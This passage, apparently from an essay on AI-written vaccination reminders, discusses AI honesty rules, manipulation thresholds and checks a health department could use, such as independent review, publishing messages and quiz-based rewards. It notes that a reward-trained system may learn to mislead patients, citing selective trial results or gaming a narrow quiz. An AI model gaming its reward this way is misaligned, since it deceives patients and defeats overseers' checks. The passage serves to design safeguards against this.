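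A department may have more freedom if it asks a model for drafts and sends them under its own name. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution cover what Claude sincerely asserts, while whether Claude helps with other people's persuasive writing depends mainly on the harm that might result. Claude could still refuse to invent a medical statistic, but mainly because of the possible harm rather than because it would be lying.

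Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation that concerns models people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. None of the six texts comes close to causing such harm. A company could therefore follow the framework fully while a health department used the company's model to send out the invented statistic.

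### Checks that a department could use

The simplest precaution is to limit what the system may change. Staff could approve a handful of texts and let the software choose only the day, the language and the nearest clinic. This would lower uptake somewhat, but perhaps not by much. In the Los Angeles trial, the reminder itself raised uptake much more than the "claim your dose" wording did.

If the department lets a model write freely, someone who isn't responsible for the uptake figures should review its messages. That person needs the full evidence as well as the texts, to spot a message that cites only the most favourable of five trial results. Reading a random sample saves time, but if 2 percent of texts are manipulative, the reviewer must read about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. It would be better to sample messages to anxious, elderly and other potentially vulnerable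 patients separately, in case the manipulative ones are concentrated there.

The department could also publish every approved version, how many people received it, which groups they belonged to, and how many were vaccinated. For personalized texts, it could publish the templates and a sample of the finished messages with private details removed. Patients could then compare their message with other people's, which would restore some of the transparency that Bovens wants. Publishing the rejected drafts as well would help researchers look for drift.

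Oxman and colleagues recommend testing important messages with the intended audience, including minority groups, to make sure people understand them correctly. A department could include such a test in the reward used to train the AI. Suppose a text that reports only the best of five vaccine trials gets 33 percent of patients vaccinated, while an honest text that reports the average of all five gets 31 percent. In a short quiz afterwards, 20 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second have roughly the right idea of the vaccine's benefit.

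The misleading text scores higher on uptake alone. If the department adds one tenth of the quiz score to the uptake score, the honest text scores 38 and the misleading text 35. In this example, any weight above 4 percent would put the honest text ahead. The quiz questions should vary and cover side effects too, or the system may learn to write texts that answer one question and mislead people about everything else.

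Another option is to reward later endorsement. A month after the campaign, the department could show patients the text they received and ask whether they were glad to have received it. It would also need to explain how the system chose the text, because patients can't endorse a method they don't know about. Their answers would help distinguish people who had merely forgotten from people who had given in to pressure.

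Patients' answers will also be biased. Someone who had the shot may approve of the text partly to justify her decision, so the survey should include people who refused and people who stopped answering messages. Some patients will also resent learning about the method only afterwards. To avoid this, the department could ask patients when they register whether they would accept emotional or personalized appeals, and send everyone else a plain reminder.
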